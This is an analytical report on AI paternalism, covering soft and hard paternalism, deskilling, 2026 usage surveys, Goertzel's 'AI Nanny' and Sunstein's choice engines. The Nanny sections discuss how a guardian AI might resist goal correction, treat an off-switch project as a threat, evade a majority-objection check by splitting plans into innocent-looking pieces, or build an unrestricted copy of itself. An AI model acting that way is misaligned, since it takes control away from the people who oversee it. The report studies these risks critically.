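# Paternalism in AI systems that manage human choices, and its effect on human abilities

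## What it means for a machine to manage people's choices

Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choice, without that person's consent, for the person's own good. Governments do this when they make motorcyclists wear helmets, and doctors do it when they keep a frightening diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have argued about the limits of paternalism at least since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and the argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Millions of people ask chatbots about their symptoms, savings and quarrels, and some writers propose far stronger systems that would run large parts of human life, because they think people would fare better that way. In this report, "machine management" means AI systems deciding, allocating or steering on people's behalf across a whole area of life, such as health or money. Would people living under machine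 management keep their abilities, lose them, or gain new ones? The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on what "ability" means, so this section begins by defining the terms.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
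2. Y has not consented;
3. X's only reason is a belief that Z will leave Y better off, or will serve Y's interests or values.

The consent condition excludes much machine management. Someone who asks an AI system to run her savings has delegated the job, so the system's choices are not paternalistic, however many it makes. The condition about reasons excludes a shopping assistant whose maker built it to sell expensive insurance; "manipulation" is a more accurate term for that. Real deployments mix motives, though, and Dworkin himself wonders whether the word "only" in this condition is too strict. X is best read as the company, employer or government that deploys the system, which avoids the question of whether software believes anything.

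Interference is the hardest of the three to define. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "nudge" for any arrangement of options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding anything, while leaving economic incentives roughly the same. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. It is debatable whether this interferes with anyone's liberty. The definition above uses the word "steering" to include nudges, because many of the ways an AI system can influence a choice are nudges.

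Soft paternalism permits interference only to make sure that people are acting voluntarily and know what they are doing. For example, a bank is softly paternalistic if it holds a large transfer to an unfamiliar account until the customer confirms that she knows the payee, and then releases the money. Hard paternalism permits interference even with someone who understands the risk and accepts it. A helmet law binds a rider who has read the accident statistics and still prefers to ride without a helmet. Soft paternalism can also involve force, as in Mill's example, which Dworkin retells. A soft paternalist may seize a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge if there is no way to warn him, but has to release him once it turns out that he knew about the damage.

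Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who would correct only the means people choose to reach their own ends, from strong ones, who would override the ends too. Both kinds of intervention arise with AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, raises the questions of when a system might, for a user's longer-term good, resist what she says she wants, and who has the standing to define that good.

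### Five steps by which a system takes over a choice

Ana, a hypothetical 30-year-old employee, has to decide how much of her pay to save for retirement and which fund to put it in.

1. The system informs. It shows Ana what she could expect at 67 if she saved 3%, 6% or 10% of her pay, and what each fund charges. She does the comparing and the choosing.
2. The system recommends. It tells her to save 8% in a particular fund. If she ignores the message, she saves nothing.
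3. The system sets a default. Her employer enrols her at 8% and she can opt out. Many employees never get round to joining a pension plan, and automatic enrolment has raised savings rates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.
4. The system decides subject to veto. Every month it picks a new rate and a new mix of investments in the light of her spending, sends her a notice, and moves the money a week later unless she stops it.
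5. The system decides alone. It sets the rate and the investments, and Ana has no way to refuse. Compulsion of this sort is much older than AI: the US government makes people contribute to Social Security. But Social Security applies general rules that a legislature passed, whereas an AI system could set different terms for each person and revise them monthly.

The big change in the list is from the recommendation to the default. In the cases before the default, nothing happens unless Ana acts. From the default on, the system's choice takes effect unless she stops it, and by the end of the list she can't stop it.

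The steps describe who formally controls a decision, which may differ from who actually makes it. If Ana follows every recommendation without reading it, an advice tool has about as much influence over her savings as a system that acts unless she vetoes it. The steps also don't correspond closely to how paternalistic a system is. Under Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, so the contributions are a default to which they have already consented. But an employer who hid a risky fund from Ana for her own good would be treating her paternalistically at the informing step, if she had a right to know about it.

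### Ability, capability, agency and autonomy

*Ability* means what a person can do or judge well without the system's help. Ana's abilities might include telling a cheap fund from an expensive one.

The concept of *capability* comes from the economist Amartya Sen. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in Crooked Timber's *The helicopter view* (2014), explains capabilities as people's real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value. Whether someone can turn her means into a result depends partly on "conversion factors", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* lists as personal, social and political, and environmental conditions. Suppose Ana has a legal right to leave the default fund, but the form is forty pages long and in a language she reads badly. She has the right but not the capability. An AI system that fills in the form for her gives her the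 capability without changing her ability.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, proposes "choice engines", AI systems that steer people towards what they would choose if informed and unbiased. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, Brendan McCord distinguishes *agency*, the power to get what one wants, from *autonomy*, which is using one's own judgement to set the standards by which one chooses. He imagines a woman who consults a choice engine about a car and takes its advice. She may get a better car than she would have picked, without having weighed the trade-offs or questioned her own priorities.

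Whether the buyer's autonomy has fallen seems to depend on what she asked. If she told the engine to find the safest car under $30,000, she set the standard and the engine only searched, so her agency rose and her autonomy didn't change. If she asked only which car to buy, and the engine inferred from her past purchases how to weigh safety against price, she may be just as pleased with the result. Her agency has risen again, but her autonomy has fallen slightly because she didn't set the weights. A defender of the engine can answer that weights inferred from her own purchases are hers. McCord replies that somebody has to sort those purchases into real preferences and mere biases, and here the engine does the sorting.

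Not everyone separates agency from autonomy in this way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that includes agency and "authenticity" (having values that are really one's own), both supported by competence. They add that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction, which makes effects on it hard to measure. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, treats "agency/autonomy" as a single risk category. Merging the two hides the tradeoff in a dilemma that *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes. People who refuse AI help may lose agency, particularly when they compete with others who accept it, while people who let AI frame their choices day after day may lose autonomy.

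### A yardstick for effects on ability

The following yardstick is this reference's own. It compares three scores on the same kind of task:

- U0 is a person's unaided performance before the system arrives.
- A is performance with the system.
- U1 is unaided performance after long use, with the system switched off.

Ability is *intact* if U1 is about equal to U0. *Dependence* means that U1 is below U0 while A is high. *Augmentation* means that A is above U0 and U1 is no lower than U0. Suppose Ana takes a test on choosing pension funds, marked out of 100, before getting an AI adviser and again two years later. The scores are invented.

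| U0 | A | U1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | Intact, though the adviser made no difference |
| 60 | 85 | 60 | Intact, and augmentation |
| 60 | 85 | 72 | Augmentation, with some learning on top |
| 60 | 85 | 45 | Dependence |

Dependence in this sense can still raise a person's average score. In the last row, if the adviser is available for a share p of Ana's decisions, her average score is 85p + 45(1 − p), which is higher than her old score of 60 whenever p is above 0.375. With an adviser that worked only half the time, she would average 65. Someone who objects to dependence therefore needs a further reason. One possible reason is that the average treats all decisions alike, but the adviser might fail on the ones that matter most. Another is that Ana has to catch the adviser's mistakes with her own judgement, which now scores 45.

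This measure does not detect skills that people never acquire. A sixteen-year-old who starts with an AI adviser might score 10 unaided at first (U0), 85 with the adviser (A) and 12 unaided later (U1). That counts as augmentation even if classmates who learned without the adviser now score 60 unaided. *Deskilling*, by contrast, is the loss through disuse of an ability one already had. To detect skills that were never acquired, we need a comparison group that never used the system. Adults need a comparison group too, since Ana might have reached 66 in those two years just by practising.

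It also leaves out whose goals the system serves, so all three scores can be high while autonomy falls. Whoever writes the test decides what counts as success. If the test rewards the largest pension at 67 and Ana would rather work less now and look after her mother, a high A measures success at something she didn't choose. If the company that sells the funds wrote the test, A may mostly measure the company's success.

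### What people hand over in late 2026

Health is the best-documented area. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 49% used chatbots, including 20% who used them for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice. A Quinnipiac University poll from the spring, covered in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, also found that 20% used AI for medical advice, though only 21% of respondents trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always. A West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025, reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), found that one in four used AI for health information of any sort. Of those who had done so in the past month, 14% said they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. For them, a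 chatbot that gives good advice may add a capability.

People seem much less willing to let an AI system make the final decision than to let it help. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reports that Americans are open to AI in tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally want a human to review the result. Addition Wealth's *Americans Embrace AI in Daily Life but Still Want Human Support* (2026) found that 21% of 1,000 adults regularly used AI as a primary source for financial decisions and 5% preferred fully AI-driven guidance. Addition Wealth sells AI guidance with access to human advisers, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

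Figures on how often people ask chatbots about personal dilemmas are less reliable. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. But 43% of the participants used chatbots several times a day, compared with 16% of adults in the Pew Research Center survey, so they don't represent the public well.

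*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 140,834 messages, dating up to August 2026, donated by 52 US users. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, sorted the messages by what the user was asking for. Among questions on subjective personal matters, the share asking the chatbot to pick a course of action ("What should my fitness goals be?") rose over time, while the share asking it to lay out options fell. In terms of the five steps, this is a move from informing to recommending. The study doesn't show whether systems act on their own, because its categories leave out tasks that the AI carries out itself. All the participants already used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for other people.

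Those users misjudged their own habits. Asking for a decision ranked fourth among the uses they reported but first in their logs, so the survey answers above should be treated with some caution. So should a poll in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), in which 39% of LLM users said they were growing overly dependent on LLMs for answers. Their answers express a worry about a habit, but without a U0 and a U1, nobody can tell whether they have lost any ability.

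## Goertzel's proposal for a temporary machine guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a single machine that would watch over everyone on Earth for up to two centuries. Its main job would be to delay the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, until people had worked out how to bring it about safely. By contrast, the chatbots that people now consult about their health and savings advise one person at a time, and anyone can stop using them.

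Goertzel put the idea forward reluctantly. He writes that he hates bosses and bureaucracies, that the Nanny irritates him, and that he wants people to think about the idea and look for alternatives rather than start building it. But he lists the machine's goals, so we can check whether any of them would preserve people's ability to manage without it.

### What the Nanny would be and do

The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as a person can. Its intelligence would be "somewhat above the human level", which Goertzel explains as perhaps the distance between humans and apes. That seems like a lot more than "somewhat". It would receive data from surveillance systems all over the world, online and offline. It would control a vast number of robots, including service robots and teacher robots, and would have links to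 home automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. It would take whichever actions it calculated would best serve a fixed set of goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to give up its power to a smarter AI before 200 years have passed;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
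- a mandate to prevent the development of technologies that would stop it from pursuing its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew about them in advance;
- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals.

He offers this as a rough description of a class of systems, and says he picked the number 200 for convenience. A year later he no longer insisted on a time limit. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have given up trying to create one. Goertzel presents a Nanny as one way that could happen, and allows for versions that either delay the Singularity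 or prevent it forever.

### Five premises

The 2011 argument for trying to build a temporary Nanny has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money.
3. People will increasingly be unable to monitor technology worldwide and head off radically dangerous events.
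4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The last premise is a value judgement, and Goertzel regards the other four as likely but not certain. He argues that if nobody can stop technology, and it keeps getting easier to misuse, then somebody has to watch for misuse. People can't do that well enough, so something smarter has to. A massively superhuman AI with dependably good goals would be ideal, but nobody knows how to build one, whereas he considers building a Nanny a very large engineering problem that might take a couple of decades. Because a permanent constraint would be bad, the Nanny has to be temporary.

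*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives the fullest support for the claim that nobody can halt technology. Goertzel and Pitt expect that once a breakthrough made human-level AI look achievable, a few countries would press ahead for the economic benefits while the rest negotiated. They also expect that secret AI research would be much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. Before any such breakthrough, regulators would struggle to define what they were banning. About a dozen AGI experts met to devise tests that might distinguish early AGI from ordinary software, but reached no definitive conclusion.

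I don't think this shows that a ban would be useless, though.

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that a ban would slow AGI development somewhat even if some countries violated it, and the Nanny's purpose is also to delay AGI. They object that the work would move to "rogue nations", whose builders might care less about ethics. The choice is therefore between a weaker delay with possibly less scrupulous builders and a much firmer delay enforced by a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

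Goertzel's only premise about human ability is that people can't monitor technology, and he takes their abilities as given. Advocates of cognitive enhancement would reject that assumption because they propose improving people's mental abilities instead.

### Does the comparison with a nanny hold?

Goertzel says the AI Nanny would protect people while "we 'grow up' collectively", as a nanny watches over children until they grow up. Children run their own lives once their nanny leaves, but when the AI Nanny's term ends, control goes to a more intelligent AI. He hopes that people could then choose to merge with AI or stay as they are, though the plan never has them take over from the machine.

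The Nanny would shut down on a fixed date, whether or not people had become more capable. If nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching it again for another couple of centuries. If people solved them after 20 years, they would still have to wait another 180. He thinks this would be no great hardship, because they would be alive and enjoying themselves. Children also come of age on a fixed date, but most of them are more capable at 18 than at 8. There is no similar reason to expect a population to be more capable after 200 years of protection.

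None of the seven goals is about keeping or building people's abilities. The closest the proposal comes is a mention of teacher robots in the list of equipment. Goertzel uses "growing up" mostly to mean research into what kind of Singularity would be good and how to create it. A few thousand scientists could make progress on that research while everyone else forgot how to run a farm or a hospital.

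Even research on the Nanny's replacement might be difficult. David Althaus posted the proposal for discussion on the forum LessWrong in *LINK* (2011). A commenter called jimrandomh pointed out that a better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it would take research and prototypes. The Nanny would then have to both block such technologies and hand over to one. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, suggested that the ban was probably meant to cover only unauthorized or unsupervised work. That removes the contradiction, but it means the Nanny would supervise the research meant to replace it.

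Elsewhere in his article, when asked how it would recognize a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This fits the stated gap in intelligence better than the comparison to a nanny, but it doesn't suggest that humans will eventually grow up and replace their supervisor.

A 200-year term would span eight generations of 25 years each. Unless the Nanny abolished death early on, everyone alive at the handover would have lived under it since birth. The main danger would therefore be people never acquiring abilities, rather than losing ones they had. That would be hard to measure, because a worldwide Nanny would leave no comparison group.

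An eighth goal, about human growth, could be added to Goertzel's rough sketch. It would suit his wider outlook, since Goertzel and Pitt describe a friendly AI as one that promotes human joy and growth while respecting people's freedom to choose. But it would sometimes conflict with the existing goals. People learn to grow food partly because they need to eat, and a machine that ends scarcity removes that reason. The designers would have to decide how much inconvenience to keep so that people still practice their skills.

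### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns whether anyone could specify the goals properly. If the designers word a goal badly, the Nanny might interpret it in a way they didn't intend, then resist correction because it is inhibited from changing its goals. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relies on the Nanny's mandate to consider that it may be misinterpreting its goals, but admits that it could misinterpret that mandate too. He would want to become familiar with the system before giving it much power, and says the real question is whether it is better than the alternatives.

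The inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose looks like the main protection for ordinary people. In the discussion that Althaus started, jimrandomh found several ways around it. Whether people object to an action depends heavily on how it is presented. Some actions are too complicated for people to understand, and a machine could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. People might also come to trust the Nanny so much that they stop objecting to anything.

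Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, describe a similar worry about a much simpler system, a program called APACHE that gave doctors medical advice. As doctors came to trust it, following its recommendations could become routine and challenging them could become difficult, until the program in effect determined treatment. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it shows how the majority test could fail without any deception. The test depends on what people would oppose if they knew about an action, so if the Nanny's care weakened their judgement, they would miss things they ought to oppose, and the main check on the Nanny would be weaker.

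The test does little to protect minorities. If a "strong majority" means two thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60% of people would oppose.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection, that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully friendly AI. If they're right, a Nanny isn't significantly easier to build, and the argument for building one first fails. Goertzel's best answer is that a friendly superintelligence has to keep its goals while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and the Nanny doesn't rewrite itself. That avoids one hard problem, but the Nanny's designers would still have to choose goals that are safe for a machine with control of the world's robots. The inhibition against self-improvement could also fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that, in general, an AI might get around such restrictions by building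 a copy of itself that lacked them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that the proposal "seems to have promise" but that it's unclear whether anyone can make it work. The Nanny would need goals precise enough to stop other AGIs without harming human interests, and they doubt that these would clearly be easier to define than the goals of a less restricted AGI. They also report a worry from Goertzel's own work with Pitt that a rapidly self-improving AGI might be easier to build than a constrained Nanny, so a reckless developer could finish first. This worry is compatible with the premise about difficulty, which compares the Nanny only with a *safe* route to the Singularity.

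In 2011, Goertzel expected advanced AGI to come from systems with explicitly written goals, like the ones he was working on. He accepted that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be much harder if its designers had a weak understanding of its internal workings, as with a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading AI models are large neural networks, which developers train instead of programming with a list of goals, and the developers don't fully know what goals the training has produced. If AGI comes from models like these, turning it into a Nanny might be much harder for the reason Goertzel gave.

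Somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake. Goertzel's whole reply to this possibility is "Oops." The design makes this worse than an ordinary engineering risk because the Nanny has an inhibition against changing its goals and a mandate to block technologies that threaten them. A group trying to build an off switch in year 30 might therefore count as a threat. Whether people could take back control after generations of machine rule depends on more than the machine's design.

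The builders might also give themselves a secret override. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them to get the password. This deterrent seems weak, because builders with a working override would have the world's robots to protect them. He also suggests, more convincingly, that an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely, but he doesn't require such a project. He thinks a Nanny could come to power through cooperation between governments or because one party installed it without asking anyone else. The second route is hard to reconcile with Goertzel and Pitt's strong scepticism about self-appointed elites who claim to know what's best for everyone, even if they are "genuine saints".

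Goertzel agrees with critics that the idea is odious, but he says government is odious too. Stone Age people didn't need a government because there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies. Larger societies with better weapons do need one, and he thinks that still more dangerous technology will make a Nanny necessary. The analogy supports having some authority over dangerous technology, but it gives much less support to the Nanny, because people couldn't vote it out as they can many governments, or move to another country to escape it, as they sometimes can now.

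The arrangement also may not stay temporary. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Althaus's post, compared it with the British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. Parliament could at least vote to let the tax lapse. Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny if the hard problems remain unsolved, which makes a similar series of renewals easy to imagine.

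### Guarding against catastrophe and managing daily life

The Nanny would have two jobs. One is to stop catastrophes, such as an engineered plague or a hostile AGI. The other is to provide for people by ending disease and scarcity, with the help of robots in their homes and workplaces. All five premises are about dangerous technology, not illness or poverty, so even if they're all true, they support only the first job. A defender could say that people with everything they need would have less reason to attack one another, but that would be an extra premise that needs its own evidence.

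Guarding is also less paternalistic. Stopping someone from releasing a virus protects other people, which is an ordinary reason for restricting liberty. Forcing a patient to accept a cure for her own good would be hard paternalism. The goals don't make clear whether this would be allowed. The phrase "involuntary death" suggests that people could choose to die, but the mandate to abolish disease has no such qualification.

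A later proposal, for "AI police", keeps only the Nanny's guarding role. It responds to the objection that the Nanny is itself superintelligent and therefore hard to control. A worldwide surveillance state would instead use narrow AI, meaning systems that each handle a limited range of tasks, to predict and stop terrorism and attempts to build an unauthorized AGI. The intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would likely first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, then extend their control to potentially dangerous people everywhere. This would avoid the risk of a superintelligent guardian with badly specified goals, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran the surveillance, and they could obviously use it against political opponents.

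AI police would threaten few of the abilities that people use in daily life. Ana, the employee choosing a pension, would still practise comparing funds, looking after her health and arguing with her landlord. A virologist might lose some laboratory skills because the guard had closed her field, and governments would lose practice at inspecting laboratories, negotiating treaties and responding to new dangers. These are the abilities a society would need if the guard broke down or left.

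A machine that chose people's pensions, planned their meals and settled their disputes would leave them little occasion to practise doing these things themselves, and it could affect nearly everyone. The danger to people's abilities comes mainly from handing over the decisions and the practice, which a machine could often avoid while still ending scarcity. A vaccine that ends malaria takes no decisions away from people, and free food gives them more options if they still decide what to cook. Goertzel's design leaves open whether the machine would take over such decisions.

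By 2026 people were asking about a stronger, permanent kind of manager. They wanted to know whether the future would be good if a superintelligence, more capable than whole companies and societies, took control of civilization and used that control for people's benefit. One condition under discussion is that it pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody knows how to specify this, or how to make a superintelligence pursue it.

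Another argument is that the condition rules out the manager. People generally try to gain control over their surroundings, so their idealized wishes would include keeping control of their own future. A superintelligence that took that control away would be acting against those wishes, even if it did so without violence and kept everyone healthy. The final step rests on intuition rather than proof, and it depends on whether people want control for its own sake. They often seem to want it as a means to safety, health and wealth, and they willingly give it up to surgeons and pilots. A manager that reliably provided those things might be acceptable if control is only a means to them, but good management could not fully make up for the loss if people also value running their own affairs.

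However, keeping control wouldn't necessarily preserve ability. A population that had accepted every recommendation for a century might be unable to tell when to overrule its manager, even if it still had the right to.

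## Sunstein's case for AI that steers choices but lets people refuse

Cass Sunstein's choice engines are much milder than Goertzel's Nanny because people can refuse what the machine picks for them. Sunstein teaches law at Harvard and ran the White House office that oversees federal regulation from 2009 to 2012. He outlined the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it in *Brave New World?* (2024), which a law journal published in 2025. In *Liberal AI* he argues that choice engines are compatible with the liberal tradition.

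### The argument

Sunstein starts with the failures of policies that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, and may just make the second group feel ashamed. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A policy can therefore improve average behaviour and still make people worse off, if it influences people who had no need to change or upsets the people it was meant to help.

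Sunstein argues that people choose badly mainly because they lack information or have biases, such as too much optimism or too strong an attachment to the status quo. The bias he discusses most is present bias, which means giving the future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify. It creates an internality, a cost that a person's choice imposes on their own future self. This concept assumes that Ana at 30 and Ana at 67 are the same person. If they were two people, neglecting the older one might be unkind, but it wouldn't be a mistake about Ana's own interests. Sunstein acknowledges this puzzle and assumes they are the same person.

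A choice engine would correct internalities one person at a time. The user describes what she wants, for example a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. The engine returns a few suitable models. It might rank them as Good, Better and Best, or present a single model as "Best For You" and show the others on request.

How paternalistic a choice engine is depends on its design. A plain menu of options isn't paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic engine would put obstacles in front of the options it rates badly, such as an "are you sure?" message or several extra clicks. A highly paternalistic one would block those options.

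Sunstein generally prefers to let people refuse, because their tastes differ. But he treats freedom of choice as a presumption that evidence of large internalities (harms people do to their future selves) can override. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) describes when this might happen. The case for compulsion gets stronger when all or most people err. Steering often does better than compulsion when people differ, and leaving them alone makes sense when they also have good information and no biases. In his theory, the right to refuse therefore depends partly on how many people choose well.

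### Three people buy the same car

Sunstein imagines a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves its owner $8,000 over ten years. Even quite short-sighted buyers would take such a bargain. In his next example, the saving is the same but the price difference is $3,000.

Saving $800 a year for ten years is worth about $6,490 today at a discount rate of 4%, so someone who pays the extra $3,000 for the economical car ends up about $3,490 better off. But Sunstein cites research by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who found that car buyers treated $1 of discounted fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. If Ana thinks like these buyers, she values the fuel saving at between $1,040 and $2,530. That is less than the extra $3,000, so she buys the cheaper car, and the internality is $3,490.

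Two other buyers have better reasons to choose the cheaper car. Ben drives a quarter as far as Ana, so he would save only a quarter as much on fuel. Chloe drives as far as Ana but needs room for her mother's wheelchair. Only the cheaper car has that room, which is worth $4,000 to her.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel saving, in today's money | $6,490 | $1,620 | $6,490 |
| Extra purchase price | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
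| Value of the wheelchair space | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Net gain from the economical car | $3,490 | −$1,380 | −$510 |

Each of them tells the engine how far they drive, and it recommends the cheaper car to Ben. A regulation that took that car off the market would have cost him $1,380, which is why Sunstein thinks personalised engines can improve on rules that apply to everyone.

The engine ranks the economical car first for Ana and shows her the saving, but she'll still prefer the cheaper car if she counts a dollar of fuel as 39 cents. Fuel economy labels in the US already show five-year fuel costs or savings, and Sunstein suspects that buyers with present bias may give them too little attention. The engine might also have to make the economical car the default or add a warning.

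If the engine asks Chloe about wheelchairs, it recommends the right car. Otherwise it treats her exactly like Ana, and her right to refuse saves her from losing $510. But any warnings and extra clicks that change Ana's mind will also make it harder for Chloe to choose the car she needs. Better personalisation would help, but the engine can't tell from their choices alone which of the three is making a mistake, because they all want the same car. Even Ana might be right to choose the cheaper car. If she were paying 25% interest on a credit card, it would make sense for her to discount future savings at 25% a year, and the fuel saving would then be worth only about $2,860 to her.

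It's also unclear how many real buyers are like Ana. Sunstein cites other studies in which buyers responded to changes in petrol prices, which suggests they pay attention to fuel costs. In another study, giving people information about fuel economy didn't change which cars they bought. This could mean they already knew what they wanted, or that the information didn't correct their bias. A lot of money depends on the answer. When the Obama administration tightened fuel economy standards, it projected $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, 84% of it from drivers' savings on fuel. If most drivers had good reasons for buying less economical cars, the real benefit to them would have been much smaller.

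### Mill, Hayek and who knows best

One traditional liberal argument against letting somebody else choose Ana's car is that she knows her own life best. According to Brendan McCord's account of *Liberal AI* for the Cosmos Institute, Sunstein finds this argument in Mill and in the economist Friedrich Hayek. Mill wrote that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else." Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies, that markets use knowledge better than a central planner could because much of it concerns particular times and places and is scattered among the people who live there.

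On this reading, both are claims about information, so their strength depends on how much more the chooser knows than the outsider. An official in Mill's time knew almost nothing about any particular buyer. An AI system with access to Ana's mileage, bank records and past purchases would have a great deal of information about her and might estimate her fuel costs better than she could. It would have less need of general presumptions, and this particular argument for leaving her alone would weaken as the system's information about her improved.

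The car example suggests that AI weakens the argument unevenly. Ana's mistake is about something a machine can calculate, but Chloe's reason is the kind of private knowledge Mill had in mind. The engine will have that information only if she mentions it or somebody has recorded it. Asking her takes little effort, but the designers have to think of the question or at least give her a way to volunteer the information.

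Sunstein also bases freedom of choice on autonomy and dignity, so he would still have some reason to let people refuse an engine that knew everything about them. McCord reports his remark that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge but its "music is romantic", and objects that he then ignores this romantic side, including Mill's view that people develop their judgement by choosing. In *The Storrs Lectures* (2013), Sunstein had already argued that the strongest objections to paternalism concern people's welfare rather than their autonomy. This makes the loss of an ability one more harm to weigh against the benefits.

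### Choosing not to choose

In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein argues that many people would like to hand over decisions about their health or pensions to an institution they trust, because they are short of time or know that they lack information. He thinks that overriding this wish is itself paternalistic. If Ana asks an engine to pick her car and a regulator insists, for her own good, that she compare the models herself, the regulator is interfering with her choice. She has used her agency to get what she wanted, a car she didn't have to research. New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, gives satellite navigation as an everyday example.

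For Sunstein, whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on the cost of making decisions and the cost of getting them wrong. Suppose comparing cars would take Ana 12 hours, which she values at $25 an hour, and her mistakes would cost her $400 on average. An AI choosing for her would take none of her time, and its mistakes would cost her $200. She should delegate, because choosing for herself would cost $700 in total.

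But choosing might also teach her something. Sunstein accepts that learning, and developing one's own preferences and values, can be reasons for people to choose for themselves. What Ana learned would have to be worth more than $500 to make choosing for herself the better option. That's unlikely if she buys a car once a decade, but it could easily be true of decisions she makes every week, such as what to eat or how much to spend. Looking at a single decision leaves out this benefit, because the learning helps her with later ones.

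Sunstein's argument is strongest when someone has asked for the help. It is much weaker when he extends it to people who would choose not to choose "if they were asked". An employer who enrols Ana in a fund without asking can guess that she would have agreed, but she hasn't consented. Sunstein's own survey work is a reason to be cautious about such guesses. When he asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data on their past choices to anticipate what they will want, most preferred to choose actively.

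### The dangers Sunstein concedes

Sunstein lists three dangers in *Brave New World?*. An engine might be crude, relying on a few facts such as age and income and giving everyone much the same advice. It might also have biases of its own. Researchers have found some human biases in large language models, and Sunstein thinks AI could also have new ones that nobody can anticipate. Users would find these new biases especially hard to guard against.

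The third danger is that the people who build the engine may not want to help its users. An engine that detects that Ana neglects future costs could be used to warn her about them, or to sell her a car with a low price and an enormous fuel bill. In 2024, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, and it produced ten techniques. One was to quote the monthly payment instead of the total price. Another was to make the target car look like good value by showing it next to a slightly more expensive but less attractive model.

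In *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics* (2026), Sunstein and the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill repeat their 2025 book's warning that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable when companies personalise what they offer. These may be the people who would gain most from an honest engine, but the right to refuse gives them little protection if they can't tell whether the engine they're using is honest.

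Sunstein therefore wants governments to update consumer protection law. They could restrict hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than another option in some respect and better in none. Such rules would cover a pension fund that charges more than an otherwise identical one, but not an engine that nudges Ana towards a car that is slightly too expensive for her but has nicer seats, because there is no clear standard for calling that a bad choice.

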